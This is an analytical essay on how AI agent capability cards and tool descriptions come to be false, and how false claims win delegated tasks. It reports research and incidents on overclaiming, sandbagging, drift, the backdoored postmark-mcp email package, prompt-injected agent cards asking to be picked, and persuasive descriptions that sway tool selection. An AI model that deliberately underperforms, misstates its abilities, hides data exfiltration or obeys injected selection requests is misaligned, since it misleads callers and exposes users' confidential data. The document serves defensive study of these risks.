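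In February 2008, Pakistan's government ordered internet providers to block YouTube. Pakistan Telecom did so by announcing a route to 256 of YouTube's addresses, meant only for use within the country. But the announcement also reached PCCW, its carrier to the wider internet, which passed it on. Routers prefer routes to smaller blocks of addresses, and YouTube was announcing a block of 1,024, so much of the world's YouTube traffic went to Pakistan for about two hours, until PCCW withdrew the route. Nobody had set out to deceive foreign networks, but they acted on a false claim.

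Engineers later developed the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), which supports a check called origin validation. The holder of a block of addresses signs a record of which network may announce it and how narrow the announcement may be. Other networks can then reject any announcement that contradicts the record. If YouTube had signed such a record and PCCW had checked it, PCCW would have dropped Pakistan Telecom's route.

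Origin validation checks only a route's announced endpoint, not the path to it. An attacker can announce a false path that ends at the rightful network and still attract its traffic. BGPsec, a stricter standard from 2017, has each network sign its step of the path, but hardly any networks use it. Even the simpler check spread slowly. In May 2024, 35 years after BGP's first version, a monitor run by the US standards agency NIST showed signed records for just over half of the routes in IPv4, the older of the internet's two address systems. A record protects traffic only where other networks reject the routes that contradict it.

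Agent protocols look harder to repair in one respect. Registries keep official records of who holds which internet addresses, and signed records can be based on these, but no one keeps an official record of which agents can summarize an indemnification clause. However, a planner can independently test a provider without waiting for thousands of other parties to sign anything.

Defenders of the simple approach can reply that a stricter BGP might never have spread, leaving the world with no common routing system to repair. This can't be tested, but the fate of OWL-S supports it, and so does BGPsec, which networks have avoided even though the danger is well known. Wibowo and Polyzos also report that some designers of agent networks think specialized protocols discourage adoption and ordinary web standards are the better base.

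Late repairs sometimes succeed. Mittal points to Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that prove a website's identity. It arrived long after the web and made misconduct by certificate issuers much easier to detect. But a few browser makers could force the change by rejecting unlogged certificates, and BGP had no comparable group. Agent protocols might have one if most callers come to depend on a few large registries or cloud platforms.

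Designers can also choose something between a bare card and a strict protocol. Mittal proposes optional fields for reliability and evidence, which agents that don't use them can ignore. This makes the fields easy to introduce but gives them the same weakness as RPKI, where each party can wait for others to go first. That problem is still easy to overcome while only a few hundred public cards exist, although old versions are already staying in use. Eon was still running version 0.3 five months after the release of A2A v1.0.

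## How does a capability claim come to be false?

A capability claim can be false because the provider lied, but a provider can also misjudge itself, or publish a true claim and then change the agent behind it. The clause summarizer from the contract review could end up with a false card in at least six ways:

| Cause | How it could happen to the clause summarizer | Does the provider know? |
|---|---|---|
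| Deliberate overclaim | The developer lists the skill, knowing that the model confuses the two parties | Yes |
| Sincere overclaim | The developer wrongly expects the summaries to be right | No |
| Underclaiming | The card leaves out French contracts, which the agent handles well | Sometimes |
| Drift | The developer switches to a cheaper model, reliability falls from 0.95 to 0.60, and the card stays the same | Sometimes |
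| Hidden extra behavior | The summary is right, but the agent also sends a copy of the contract to a third party | Usually |
| Different meanings | The provider means a plain-English paraphrase, while the caller expects a legal opinion | No |

From the card alone, the planner couldn't tell which of these had happened, or whether any had.

### How often do descriptions disagree with code?

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, collected 19,200 tools from 2,214 MCP servers and had a language model judge whether each tool's code did what its description claimed. When they asked only whether the description and the code agreed, the model caught fewer than half of the mismatches in a hand-labeled sample. They therefore added a second prompt that told the model to look for mismatches, and a third to settle disagreements between the first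 two.

This method flagged 1,907 tools, about 10% of the total, and 35% of the servers had at least one flagged tool. Overclaiming was the most common problem, affecting 35% of the flagged tools. According to its description, one tool required the user to approve an order on an exchange before it went through, but the code submitted the order immediately. Another tool was described as providing weather forecasts but looked up currency exchange rates.

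The true share of mismatched tools may be somewhat higher than the 11% that the method flagged. The researchers checked 200 flagged and 200 unflagged tools by hand, and found that 8 of the flagged tools had no mismatch and 5 of the unflagged ones did. If those error rates hold for all 17,030 tools that had a usable description, about 13% are mismatched. That estimate depends heavily on just the five mismatches found among the unflagged tools.

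None of these figures separates lies from mistakes. Shi and colleagues point out that a mismatch can come from vague wording or outdated documentation. The study also measures what a tool does, not how well it does it, so it would find no mismatch in the clause summarizer, whose code does send the clauses to a model and return a summary.

### Deliberate overclaims

Providers can most easily lie about what callers can't see, such as which model does the work. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines services that resell access to well-known companies' models. It identifies 17 of these services and audits 24 endpoints, the addresses where customers' programs send requests. The audit compares each endpoint's behavior with "fingerprints", patterns that help identify a model. The fingerprints of some endpoints matched a different model from the one advertised.

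A seller can profit by charging for an expensive model and running a cheap one. A fingerprint can reveal the switch, but it doesn't prove that the seller lied. The seller may be a reseller that buys from another reseller, and the fingerprint can't show which of them made the switch.

### Providers that are wrong about themselves

A provider can also overclaim in good faith, because nobody involved knows how good it is. Researchers have studied this by asking language models, before they attempt a task, to predict whether they will succeed.

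In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python programming tasks, and separately had them try the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most ranked the tasks better than chance, tending to give higher estimates to the ones they solved.

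A model can be overconfident and still rank tasks well. If it predicts a 90% chance of success on tasks it solves 60% of the time, and 70% on tasks it solves 30% of the time, both estimates are far too high, but a caller can still tell which tasks the model is more likely to solve. Researchers measure ranking with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

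In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested three coding models on 100 software tasks, most of which required changes to several files. Before each attempt, a copy of the model read the existing code, without running it, and estimated the chance of success. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates averaged 99%, but it succeeded on 22% of the tasks. Copies that reviewed the finished work were also overconfident. Those of GPT-5.2-Codex predicted 73% success when the real rate was 35%, and those of Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61% when it was 27%.

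Small models may be a better guide to cheap providers. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared a large model, GLM-5.2, with two small enough to run on a consumer device. The tasks involved typing commands into a computer, for example to configure a system or repair a program.

At the other extreme, *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) used unsolved mathematics. The researchers asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra for 100 open problems in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of solving in one or two sessions. They dropped 13 problems, mostly because someone had already solved them or because they were badly stated. The model worked on the list for about three weeks and solved 9 of the remaining 87.

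| Model | Tasks | Average prediction before the attempt | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 100 command-line tasks | 86% | 73% |
| Tmax-9B | The same | 77% | 55% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | The same | 80% | 42% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 software tasks | 99% | 22% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | 87 open mathematical problems | 62% | 10% |

(The predictions in the first three rows are approximate. They add the overestimate that Suvarna and colleagues report to each model's success rate.)

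Qwen3.5-9B predicted almost as much success as GLM-5.2 but solved far fewer tasks. On one task from a harder set, both models predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts, and Qwen3.5-9B never did. A caller comparing these claims would have had no reason to prefer GLM-5.2. Applying the same correction to every model wouldn't have solved the problem, because on the main set GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points and Qwen3.5-9B by 38.

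The mathematical result probably makes the model look more overconfident than it is in general. The result covers only problems that the model rated at 50% or higher, and selecting problems this way tends to include those whose difficulty the model underestimated. But a provider does something similar when it lists the skills it thinks it is good at. The ratings were still useful for ranking the problems, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems that it rated at 75% or higher (24%), but only 5 of the other 70 (7%).

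### Do newer models or feedback help?

More capable models are not reliably better at predicting their own success. In the programming experiment by Barkan and colleagues, overconfidence fell as general ability rose among Claude models, but not among Llama or GPT models. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) found that larger models rated their confidence and ability more accurately on standard tasks. On hard tasks, their confidence ratings were still far from accurate, and asking how much effort a task would take gave less optimistic answers. If callers delegate harder work as models improve, overconfidence could persist.

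Comparisons of overconfidence between strong and weak models can also mislead, because a strong model has less room to overestimate itself. A model that succeeds 73% of the time can't overestimate its success rate by more than 27 percentage points. GLM-5.2 overestimated its rate by 13 of a possible 27 points and Tmax-9B by 22 of a possible 45, about half the maximum in both cases. By this measure, Tmax-9B was no more overconfident than the larger GLM-5.2, although Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its rate by about two-thirds of the maximum.

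Models seem to gain some self-knowledge as they get larger. In *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked models to list everything they knew about specific topics. At sufficient scale, all the models tested showed some understanding of how much they knew. However, judging this is probably easier than predicting the outcome of a task with many steps.

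*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) suggests one reason size doesn't help more. It compared models' predictions about their own tendencies, such as telling users what they want to hear, with their actual behavior. Leading models' predictions fit smaller models' behavior about as well as they fit the leading models' own behavior. A model that relies on a general picture of AI assistants would describe weak and strong agents in much the same way.

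Experience makes some models more cautious. In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model a series of nine programming contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. They chose the tasks so that the model could solve about half of them and would earn nothing on average by accepting every contract. The model saw the result of each contract it accepted before deciding on the next. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behavior and made roughly nothing. Even Sonnet 3.5 got no better at telling which tasks it could solve, so its profits came from accepting fewer contracts.

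Training can improve the ranking itself. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained agents to match their stated confidence to their actual results. The AUROC of their first predictions, made before they had seen any effect of their actions, rose from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700. Many rankings would still be wrong at these levels.

A different prompt can also lower a model's estimates without making them more informative. Kaddour and colleagues told reviewing models to search for bugs before they estimated the chance of success. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by about the same amount for good and bad work. The other two models seemed to get better at telling good work from bad, but the sample was too small to be sure.

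These experiments don't directly measure how accurate agent cards are, because a developer usually writes the card and can test the agent first. They are more relevant when a developer has the model write its own card or relies on it to reject tasks it can't do, or when an agent has to state its chance of success to bid for a job. *MarketBench* (2026) found that models were poor at predicting both their chance of success on software tasks and how many tokens (the units of text that determine cost) they would use.

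### Underclaiming

A caller rarely finds out about work a provider could have done but didn't offer. The omission is often accidental. Shi and colleagues found that 2,170 of their 19,200 tools had no description at all. They suspect that some developers leave out a comment in the code because they don't realize that a common software kit can copy it into the tool's description.

A model can also underrate itself. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 estimated its chance of success at 17% on average when it was three-quarters of the way through the tasks, below its actual success rate of 27%. An agent that acted on such estimates might abandon work it was about to finish correctly.

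An agent can also underclaim deliberately, for instance when payment rules reward it for looking weak. When a model deliberately scores below its ability on a test, researchers call it sandbagging. Barkan and colleagues argue that overconfidence makes sandbagging harder to do well. Suppose a model aims for a score of 50 on a test of 100 questions. It tries to answer the 50 it expects to get right and fails the rest on purpose. If 20 of its genuine attempts are wrong, it scores 30, which might be low enough to reveal the sandbagging.

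### Drift

A provider can publish a true claim that later becomes false. Mittal is mainly concerned with a provider that replaces the model behind a card without updating the card. The developer may even expect the new model to be better.

Registries are poorly equipped to detect when a capability claim has become false. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined the public MCP registry as of August 2026. None of its 72,606 version records contained tool definitions, so the registry has no history of what each tool was supposed to do. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 370 had moved their remote address to a different host while keeping the same name. When a server moves, the protocol doesn't notify clients that have already installed it. Many of these moves may be harmless, such as a switch to another hosting company, and the study didn't measure whether any server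 became less reliable.

Kraishan also found that 41% of these 8,900 servers had made changes, such as rewriting a description or moving to a new host, while keeping the same identifiers. A rewritten description may correct an old mistake, whereas drift occurs when the text should have changed but didn't. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) reports that only 3.3% of descriptions had changed after 30 days, but the tools behind them may have been less stable.

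### A tool that also does something else

In September 2025, someone published a package called `postmark-mcp` on npm, a public library of JavaScript software. The package let agents send email and copied a genuine project of the same name. According to Postmark, the email company it impersonated, the package's author built up trust over 15 versions and then added a backdoor in version 1.0.16. From then on, the package blind-copied every email to an outside server.

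A single line of code made the Postmark-MCP package steal emails, according to SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails*, which cites the security company Koi Security. Koi put the package's downloads at 1,500 a week, though downloads don't show how many people used it. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to September 15 and the malicious version to September 17. If those dates are right, the package's author spent only two days building trust. OSV, a public database of software security problems, published its entry on the package, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), on September 26.

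The claim that the package could send email was true in every version. A caller that checked whether its messages arrived would have found nothing wrong, even while the author was collecting private messages such as password reset links.

Most extra behavior is probably less sinister. Undeclared side effects made up about a quarter of the mismatches that Shi and colleagues found. One tool was described as converting a PDF on the user's own computer, but it uploaded the file to an outside service. The developer may have seen this as a normal way to convert a file, but a user with a confidential contract would want to know about the upload.

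### One skill name, two meanings

A caller and a provider can both be sincere and still understand a skill differently. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) presents a tool for testing agents against their cards, using a weather agent as its example. The card's description offers "current weather conditions for cities", but its tags include "forecast". A planner that searches a registry for forecasts could therefore find an agent that only reports current conditions.

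The testing tool sends the agent requests that sound relevant but fall outside its skill, such as how much snow Boston got last winter. Red Hat reports that agents overstep most often on these requests, but gives no figures. An agent can also mishandle a request within its skill. Asked about the weather in Tokyo, it may describe the city's usual climate from memory, which may be accurate, when the caller meant today's conditions and the agent should have looked them up.

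### What a caller can observe

Mittal lists seven faults that can occur when one agent delegates to another. The last column of this table follows Mittal's account for the first five and infers the rest from the definitions:

| Fault | What happens | What the caller can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | The provider doesn't respond | The missing response |
| Timeout or omission | The provider is too slow or drops the request | The missed deadline |
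| Refusal | The provider declines the task | The refusal, if the provider reports it |
| Partial result | The result is incomplete or poor | The problem, if the provider reports it |
| Confident-wrong | The result is wrong but fluent, with no sign of doubt | Nothing, without a test, a reviewer or a later check |
| Drift | Reliability changes but the claim doesn't | Nothing, without checked results from different dates |
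| Misroute | The provider's skill doesn't match what the caller needs | The mismatch, if the result is obviously off topic |

Mittal regards refusal as honest and useful, but an overconfident agent may not refuse a task it can't do. In tests by Kaddour and colleagues, 62% of predictions for failed tasks put the chance of success at 70% or higher.

The faults only partly correspond to false claims. Mittal equates confident-wrong with overclaiming, but a provider whose claim is accurate will also sometimes give a wrong answer, which may be just as fluent. None of the faults covers `postmark-mcp`, which did the task it was given, or an underclaiming provider that never receives the task.

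Engineers call a fault Byzantine when the faulty component may return anything at all. The usual defense is to have several components do the same work and accept the majority's answer. Mittal objects that this defense assumes the components fail independently, whereas agents with similar training tend to make the same mistakes. Models' predictions about themselves show a similar pattern. In 87% of cases, all three models tested by Kaddour and colleagues agreed before the coding tasks on whether an attempt would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

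### Why intent matters

Penalties affect a liar and a mistaken provider differently. Suppose a caller pays $1 for a correct result, fines the provider $F for a wrong one, and can always tell them apart. A provider that estimates its probability of success as p expects to earn p − (1 − p)F dollars.

Suppose two providers each succeed at 30% of tasks, earning $1 for a success and paying a $1 fine for a failure. The first knows its real reliability, so it expects to lose 40 cents per task and has no reason to lie to get the work. The second sincerely believes its reliability is 70%, so it expects to gain 40 cents per task. It accepts the work and loses 40 cents per task on average. Barkan and colleagues found that models' decisions about contracts were roughly rational given their own estimates, so their bad decisions came mainly from inaccurate estimates.

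A higher fine doesn't solve this, because a provider decides whether to accept a task based on how often it believes it succeeds. The mistaken provider believes it succeeds 70% of the time, so it will keep accepting tasks until the fine exceeds about $2.33. At that point, a provider that really does succeed 70% of the time would also refuse.

Repeated losses could eventually drive the mistaken provider out, but only after it has failed many callers. With a record of which results were wrong, its developer could correct the card or replace the model sooner. A lying provider would learn nothing new from that record.

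## How does a false claim win a task?

A false claim harms a caller only if the caller hands over a task because of it. In A2A and MCP, a language model usually makes that decision by comparing descriptions that the competing providers wrote themselves. A provider can therefore gain work just by rewording its description.

Suppose the planner picks provider i with probability s_i. This depends on the task and on the text of all the cards, while the provider's reliability r_i matters only as far as the text reflects it. The planner's chance of a correct result is:

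s_1 r_1 + s_2 r_2 + … + s_n r_n

The two summarizers have reliabilities of 0.95 and 0.60. If their descriptions are equally attractive, each is chosen with probability 0.5 (s_1 = s_2 = 0.5), and the chance of a correct summary is 78%. If the weaker summarizer has the more attractive description, that chance falls toward 60%.

### Four agents and one request

LevelBlue's *Agent In the Middle* reports a small demonstration by SpiderLabs, the security company's research team. A consultant set up a host agent as the planner and told it to choose the most suitable of four agents based on their cards. One agent repeated text, one reported the weather and one converted currencies. The fourth agent's card claimed that it was very good at everything and included a request that the host pick it every time. The consultant then asked for the value of one British pound in US dollars.

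The host chose the fourth agent, whose card was exaggerated, over the currency converter, whose card was accurate. In its written reasoning, the host recognized that the converter existed for exactly this job and called it the most appropriate choice, but preferred the fourth agent for its supposed versatility and priority.

The consultant sent only one request to an unnamed model, which isn't enough to measure a success rate, so the subtitle's claim that such a card can "win" all the tasks is a prediction. The consultant also didn't test a card that exaggerated without asking to be picked. The model's reasoning mentions both the exaggeration and the request to be picked, so either alone might have been enough. The four agents were dummies with fixed replies, and their cards had no `skills` list, which A2A v1.0 requires. A currency converter with a detailed list of skills might have done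 better.

The attacker also needs an agent on the host's list. LevelBlue assumes the attacker has taken over an agent the host already uses, or can add a new one. An allow-list would block an unknown agent but not an approved one whose card the attacker has rewritten.

### Identical tools with different descriptions

Controlled experiments can separate the effect of wording from differences in ability. *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang et al., 2025) used requests from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of whether models call tools correctly. Each request came with the one tool needed to answer it, and the researchers added a second tool with the same function and inputs but an edited description.

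The researchers first had to account for a bias toward whichever tool was listed first. When the two tools were identical, including their descriptions, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first in 80% of cases and the second in 14%. (A model could call both.) Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, never used the second tool correctly. The researchers therefore ran every request twice, once with each tool listed first.

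This table shows how many times as often each model correctly used the edited tool as the original. A value of 1 means that the edit made no difference:

| What the edit added or changed | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Strong self-praise and a request to use the tool | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| A claim of active maintenance | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| A longer description | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| A claim that a well-known company trusts the tool | 1.3 | 1.1 |
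| A claim of 100,000 users | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Usage examples | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| A professional tone | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Several of these edits together | 12.2 | 11.2 |

With the combined edits, GPT-4.1 correctly used the edited tool in 76% of cases and the original in 6%. A user would not have noticed the change, because the model still called at least one of the tools correctly in 81% of cases, about the same as when the descriptions were identical. The original tool's provider would have lost most of its work even though its tool was no worse than before.

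The effect varied across the ten models that Faghih and colleagues tested in a second experiment. On average, models correctly used the tool with strong self-praise in 82% of cases and the original in 7%. OpenAI's o4-mini was the most sensitive to this edit, using the praised tool in 87% of cases and the original in none, even though it reasons at length before it answers. But the combined edits, which worked best on GPT-4.1, gave the edited tool only a small lead with o4-mini, at 45% to 38%. A provider that doesn't know which model a caller uses can't be sure which wording will work.

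Some of these edits are neither false nor misleading. MCP's guidance recommends usage examples, and a tool may really have an active maintainer. The experiment shows that unsupported text changes a model's choice, whether or not the text is true.

In this experiment the two tools are identical and the model has to choose one somehow, so choosing the more boastful one doesn't hurt the caller. But a planner often has to choose between providers that look identical and aren't equally good. The two summarizers, for example, can have identical cards. If the weaker one gained a 12-to-1 advantage from its wording, it would get about 92% of the tasks, and the planner's chance of a correct summary would fall from 78% to about 63%. If the stronger one gained the same advantage, the chance would rise to about 92%. Persuasive wording can therefore help a caller when the better provider uses it, but the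 caller can't tell from the wording which provider is better.

### Competition among real services

Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ToolTweak*, used descriptions of real online services instead of copies of one tool. They chose ten tasks, such as weather forecasting and checking email addresses, each with five suitable services and 100 requests. A language model rewrote one service's name and description over up to ten rounds, using data on how often the caller picked it. In a separate test, they kept the name and added a fixed passage of praise to the description.

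With five suitable services, an impartial caller would pick each about 20% of the time. The table shows how often six models picked the promoted service. In the columns marked "neutral", the caller's model first restated the descriptions in objective language:

| Model | Original text | Rewritten | Rewritten, neutral | Praise added | Praise added, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 20% | 82% | 49% | 69% | 30% |
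| GPT-OSS-20B | 19% | 74% | 63% | 76% | 38% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 20% | 51% | 33% | 89% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 19% | 49% | 30% | 56% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | 46% | 34% | 61% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 20% | 34% | 27% | 38% | 20% |

The fixed passage beat the rewritten text on five of the six models, so a provider doesn't need much skill or computing power to attract more work. The drop after neutral restatement is good evidence that the praise caused much of the increase. The rewritten text kept more of its advantage, perhaps because its bias was in its selection of facts as well as in its adjectives.

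The percentages for rewritten text are probably somewhat too high because Sneh and colleagues report the best of the ten rounds. If rewriting had no effect and each round were an independent sample of 100 choices, the best round would still average about 26% by chance. This matters for interpreting Llama's 34% but makes little difference to DeepSeek's 82%.

The researchers changed only the promoted service's name and description, so its real ability stayed the same. But its four competitors weren't identical to it, and the study measured only which service the model picked, so it can't show whether callers ended up with worse forecasts.

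Sneh and colleagues found that models can also strongly prefer one of two identical tools when their names differ only by a final 1 or 2. Faghih and colleagues used names of this kind, but the names can't explain why Qwen2.5-7B favored some of their edits by seven to one or more, because it used the two tools almost equally often after several other edits.

### When the tool has a hidden purpose

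In *Attractive Metadata Attack*, Mo, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a tool that secretly collected users' personal data. They put it in ten simulated workplaces, such as an IT department and an investment manager's office, and refined its name, description and inputs so that agents there would choose it. The attacker knew what kind of work the agent did and which tools it had in one version of the test, but knew neither in the other.

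| Model | Agent called the tool: attacker knew the setting | Agent called the tool: attacker did not |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 27B | 96% | 83% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 95% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 95% | 39% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 81% | 23% |

A description tailored to the job worked well on all four models, but a general one was much less effective on two of them. On those two, a card that describes an agent as able to do everything might not work as well as it did in LevelBlue's demonstration.

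These percentages can't be compared with those from the other two experiments. Mo and colleagues compared their method with rival attacks, not with the same tool under a plain description, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of wording. The closest comparison was a malicious tool whose description a model wrote without repeated refinement. Agents called that tool in 72% to 90% of cases when the attacker knew the setting, and refinement added 4 to 12 percentage points. The study also didn't hold ability fixed, because the malicious tool did something ordinary tools don't. An agent may also call several tools during one job, so a call to the malicious tool doesn't mean a competitor lost the work.

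The researchers repeated the test with tools connected through MCP. When the attacker knew the setting, the rate for GPT-4o-mini stayed at 81%, and the rates for the other three models fell by 6 to 11 percentage points. This small effect is unsurprising, since MCP doesn't check descriptions.

All the models in these three experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may choose differently. The problem hasn't gone away, though. In October 2026, *Spoofing the Toolbox* (Dai, Sun and Tao) reported success rates of up to 92% for deceptive tool descriptions.

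### Cloaked agents

A provider can also win a task with a card that lists only real skills. In capability cloaking, an agent has functions that its card leaves out. This is one of six kinds of attack that *A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested on the A2A project's sample travel, healthcare and finance programs. Several of the six succeeded every time.

Cloaking means that an agent has a function its provider hasn't declared, as was the case with the email package `postmark-mcp`. A provider can also claim a skill that its agent lacks.

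The benchmark therefore measures cloaking by the damage it does, not by whether the cloaked agent gets selected. Li and colleagues place one cloaked agent in a group of harmless ones and record how far the group's performance on ordinary tasks drops. This would catch an agent that spoils results, but it could miss one like `postmark-mcp`, because secretly copying messages needn't make the group worse at its tasks.

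A different test, called card spoofing, does involve selection. The planner sees one genuine card and ten altered copies, and the attack succeeds unless the planner identifies the genuine one. A planner choosing at random would fail 10 times out of 11, or about 91% of the time. A high attack success rate would therefore show that the planner can't tell the cards apart, but not that it favors false cards over genuine ones.

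### The 310 public cards

The experiments show what persuasive text can do, but not how many providers use it. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues looked for it in the 310 public agent cards from their scan of the web. Two annotators read every card independently and labeled it benign, suspicious or malicious. They then discussed the cards on which they disagreed and settled on these labels:

| Label | Cards | Share |
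|---|---|---|
| Benign | 282 | 91% |
| Suspicious | 27 | 9% |
| Malicious | 1 | 0.3% |

The annotators had agreed on 300 cards (97%) before the discussion, but they would have agreed on about 84% by chance if each had assigned their labels at random in the same numbers. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Of the 33 cards that at least one annotator had found suspicious or malicious, they initially agreed on 23. All ten disagreements were over whether a card was benign or suspicious, so the boundary between advertising and manipulation is evidently hard to draw.

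The one malicious card belongs to an agent called Einstein, which works with cryptocurrency and blockchain data. The card advertises 94.7% accuracy and the widest protocol support in the industry. A sentence in the middle of this promotional text states that Einstein should be "the top recommendation" when a model recommends tools of its kind. Both annotators independently labeled the card malicious.

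The label refers to the attempt to influence the model's choice. It does not show that Einstein steals data or does poor work, and Einstein's developer may have thought of the sentence as marketing. Sneh and colleagues compare this kind of writing to search engine optimization, in which website owners adjust their pages to rank higher. The comparison seems fair, except that a person usually looks at a list of results before choosing one, while a planner can act on its choice immediately.

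The annotators judged only the text of the cards and didn't test whether the agents performed as claimed, so the table doesn't show that 91% of providers are honest. The contract summarizer's card would probably be labeled benign because it lists a plausible skill in plain language, even though the summaries are often wrong. A suspicious card could belong to an excellent agent whose provider described it in overenthusiastic marketing language. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues also didn't test whether the suspicious cards, or Einstein's, win more tasks.

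The small number of manipulative cards is only mildly reassuring. Public cards are rare, so there may be little money yet in attracting strangers' agents. A survey of a few hundred early cards can't show what providers will write once there is more money to be made.

### Persuading and misrepresenting

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues separate cards that manipulate selection from cards that misrepresent capabilities. The first kind pushes the planner toward a provider without changing what the agent does, while the second gives the planner a wrong idea of what the agent does. Here are the three types of manipulation under each heading, applied to the contract summarizer:

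| Aim | Type | What the summarizer's card might do |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulate selection | Indirect injection | Give the planner an order instead of a description |
| Manipulate selection | Ranking manipulation | Claim to beat its rivals, or quote an accuracy figure without support |
| Manipulate selection | Evaluator manipulation | Ask an automated checker for a favorable verdict |
| Misrepresent capabilities | Skill deception | List contract summaries that the agent can't produce |
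| Misrepresent capabilities | Skill chaining | List skills that look harmless separately but are risky together |
| Misrepresent capabilities | Out-of-context skills | Offer to transfer money, which has nothing to do with contracts |

The other four types in their classification cover ways of hiding such content from automated checkers.

A provider can manipulate selection without making a false claim about its agent by giving the planner an order, which is neither true nor false. FIPA's sincerity rule for informing another agent wouldn't cover the order, because an order is a request. Skill deception needs no persuasion, because a provider can write a short, sober card in the usual style and list a skill its agent doesn't have.

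Real cards can misrepresent an agent and manipulate selection at the same time. If Einstein's accuracy figure is wrong, it misrepresents the agent as well as influencing the ranking. The card in LevelBlue's demonstration combined a false claim to do everything with an order to choose the agent. The experiment by Faghih and colleagues is a purer case of manipulating selection, because both tools did the same thing.

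A caller needs different defenses against self-praise and false skills. Restating descriptions in neutral language weakens self-praise, as in the results for the six models, but it leaves a false skill in place because a claim such as "summarizes indemnification clauses" is already neutral.

Neutral language also has a limit when every listed skill is real. Sneh and colleagues describe the ideal defense as one that leads the caller to use all capable tools equally often. That is fair to providers of equal quality, but with the two summarizers it only returns the planner to choosing at random. To do better, the planner needs information about which summarizer is more reliable, and rewording their self-descriptions doesn't provide it. Faghih and colleagues likewise doubt that making models less sensitive to wording will be enough, and propose giving them information about how each tool has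 behaved in past use.

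## What happens to the work after it goes to the wrong agent?

The planner now has a summary that wrongly says the customer is liable for patent suits, when the contract makes the supplier liable. Suppose the planner still has to list the customer's risks, recommend changes to the contract and write a cover note for the lawyers. It lists patent suits as a risk, recommends asking the supplier to accept a liability it already has, and presents this in the cover note as the main point to negotiate. Each step is reasonable given the one before, and none produces an error message.

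The mistake also becomes harder to find. A lawyer comparing the summary with the clause would quickly see that the parties were reversed. But the cover note contains only negotiating advice, so its reader would have to trace that advice back to the summary and then to the contract.

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, measured this effect in financial reports produced by a chain of four agents. The first agent took figures from company filings, the second calculated changes and ratios, the third wrote a narrative, and the fourth reviewed it for consistency without seeing the filings. They planted 346 false figures in the first agent's output and had GPT-4o look for suspicious claims after each stage. It caught 72% of the false figures after the first stage but only 51% after the last. Even with a program that compared the text with reference figures, the detection rate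 fell from 92% to 67%. In the paper's example, a false figure for Boeing's costs becomes a false growth rate, which the third agent then attributes to supply chain disruptions.

Experiments with planted errors can measure how mistakes spread, but not how often agents make them or what kind they make. *MAESTRO* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied failures that arose naturally in 12 multi-agent systems. About 75% were silent failures, in which the system returned a plausible but unusable answer and reported no problem. Wrong facts made up 28% of all failures, and vague or incomplete answers made up 48%. Crashes and timeouts, which ordinary software can detect, made up only 8%. The split between types is approximate because language models classified the failures, and different models sometimes gave different labels.

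### Money, data and the idle provider

The fee for the bad summary may be the smallest loss. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, two small OpenAI models cost an average of 3 to 4 cents per task. But if a lawyer finds the mistake at the end, the planner also has to redo the list of risks, the recommendations and the note. If nobody finds it, the customer may make a concession in negotiations to get protection it already had.

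The planner has also sent a confidential contract to a company it knows little about. Getting a better summary from someone else doesn't undo that disclosure, which would have happened even if the first summary had been right. If the provider passes part of the job on, the contract may reach other companies without the planner knowing, because A2A doesn't show a caller what happens inside a provider.

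The summarizer with a reliability of 0.95 got no work, so it lost a fee and a chance to show a customer what it can do. The job looks successful to the planner, which therefore has no reason to try another provider next time.

### How errors add up along a chain

Mittal extends the contract example to a chain of agents. The planner asks agent A to extract the obligations, A asks B to summarize the clauses, and B asks C to resolve the cross-references. Assume that the final answer is right only if every agent does its part correctly, and that one agent's failure makes another's no more or less likely. The probability of a correct final answer is then the product of the reliabilities:

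R = r_1 × r_2 × … × r_n

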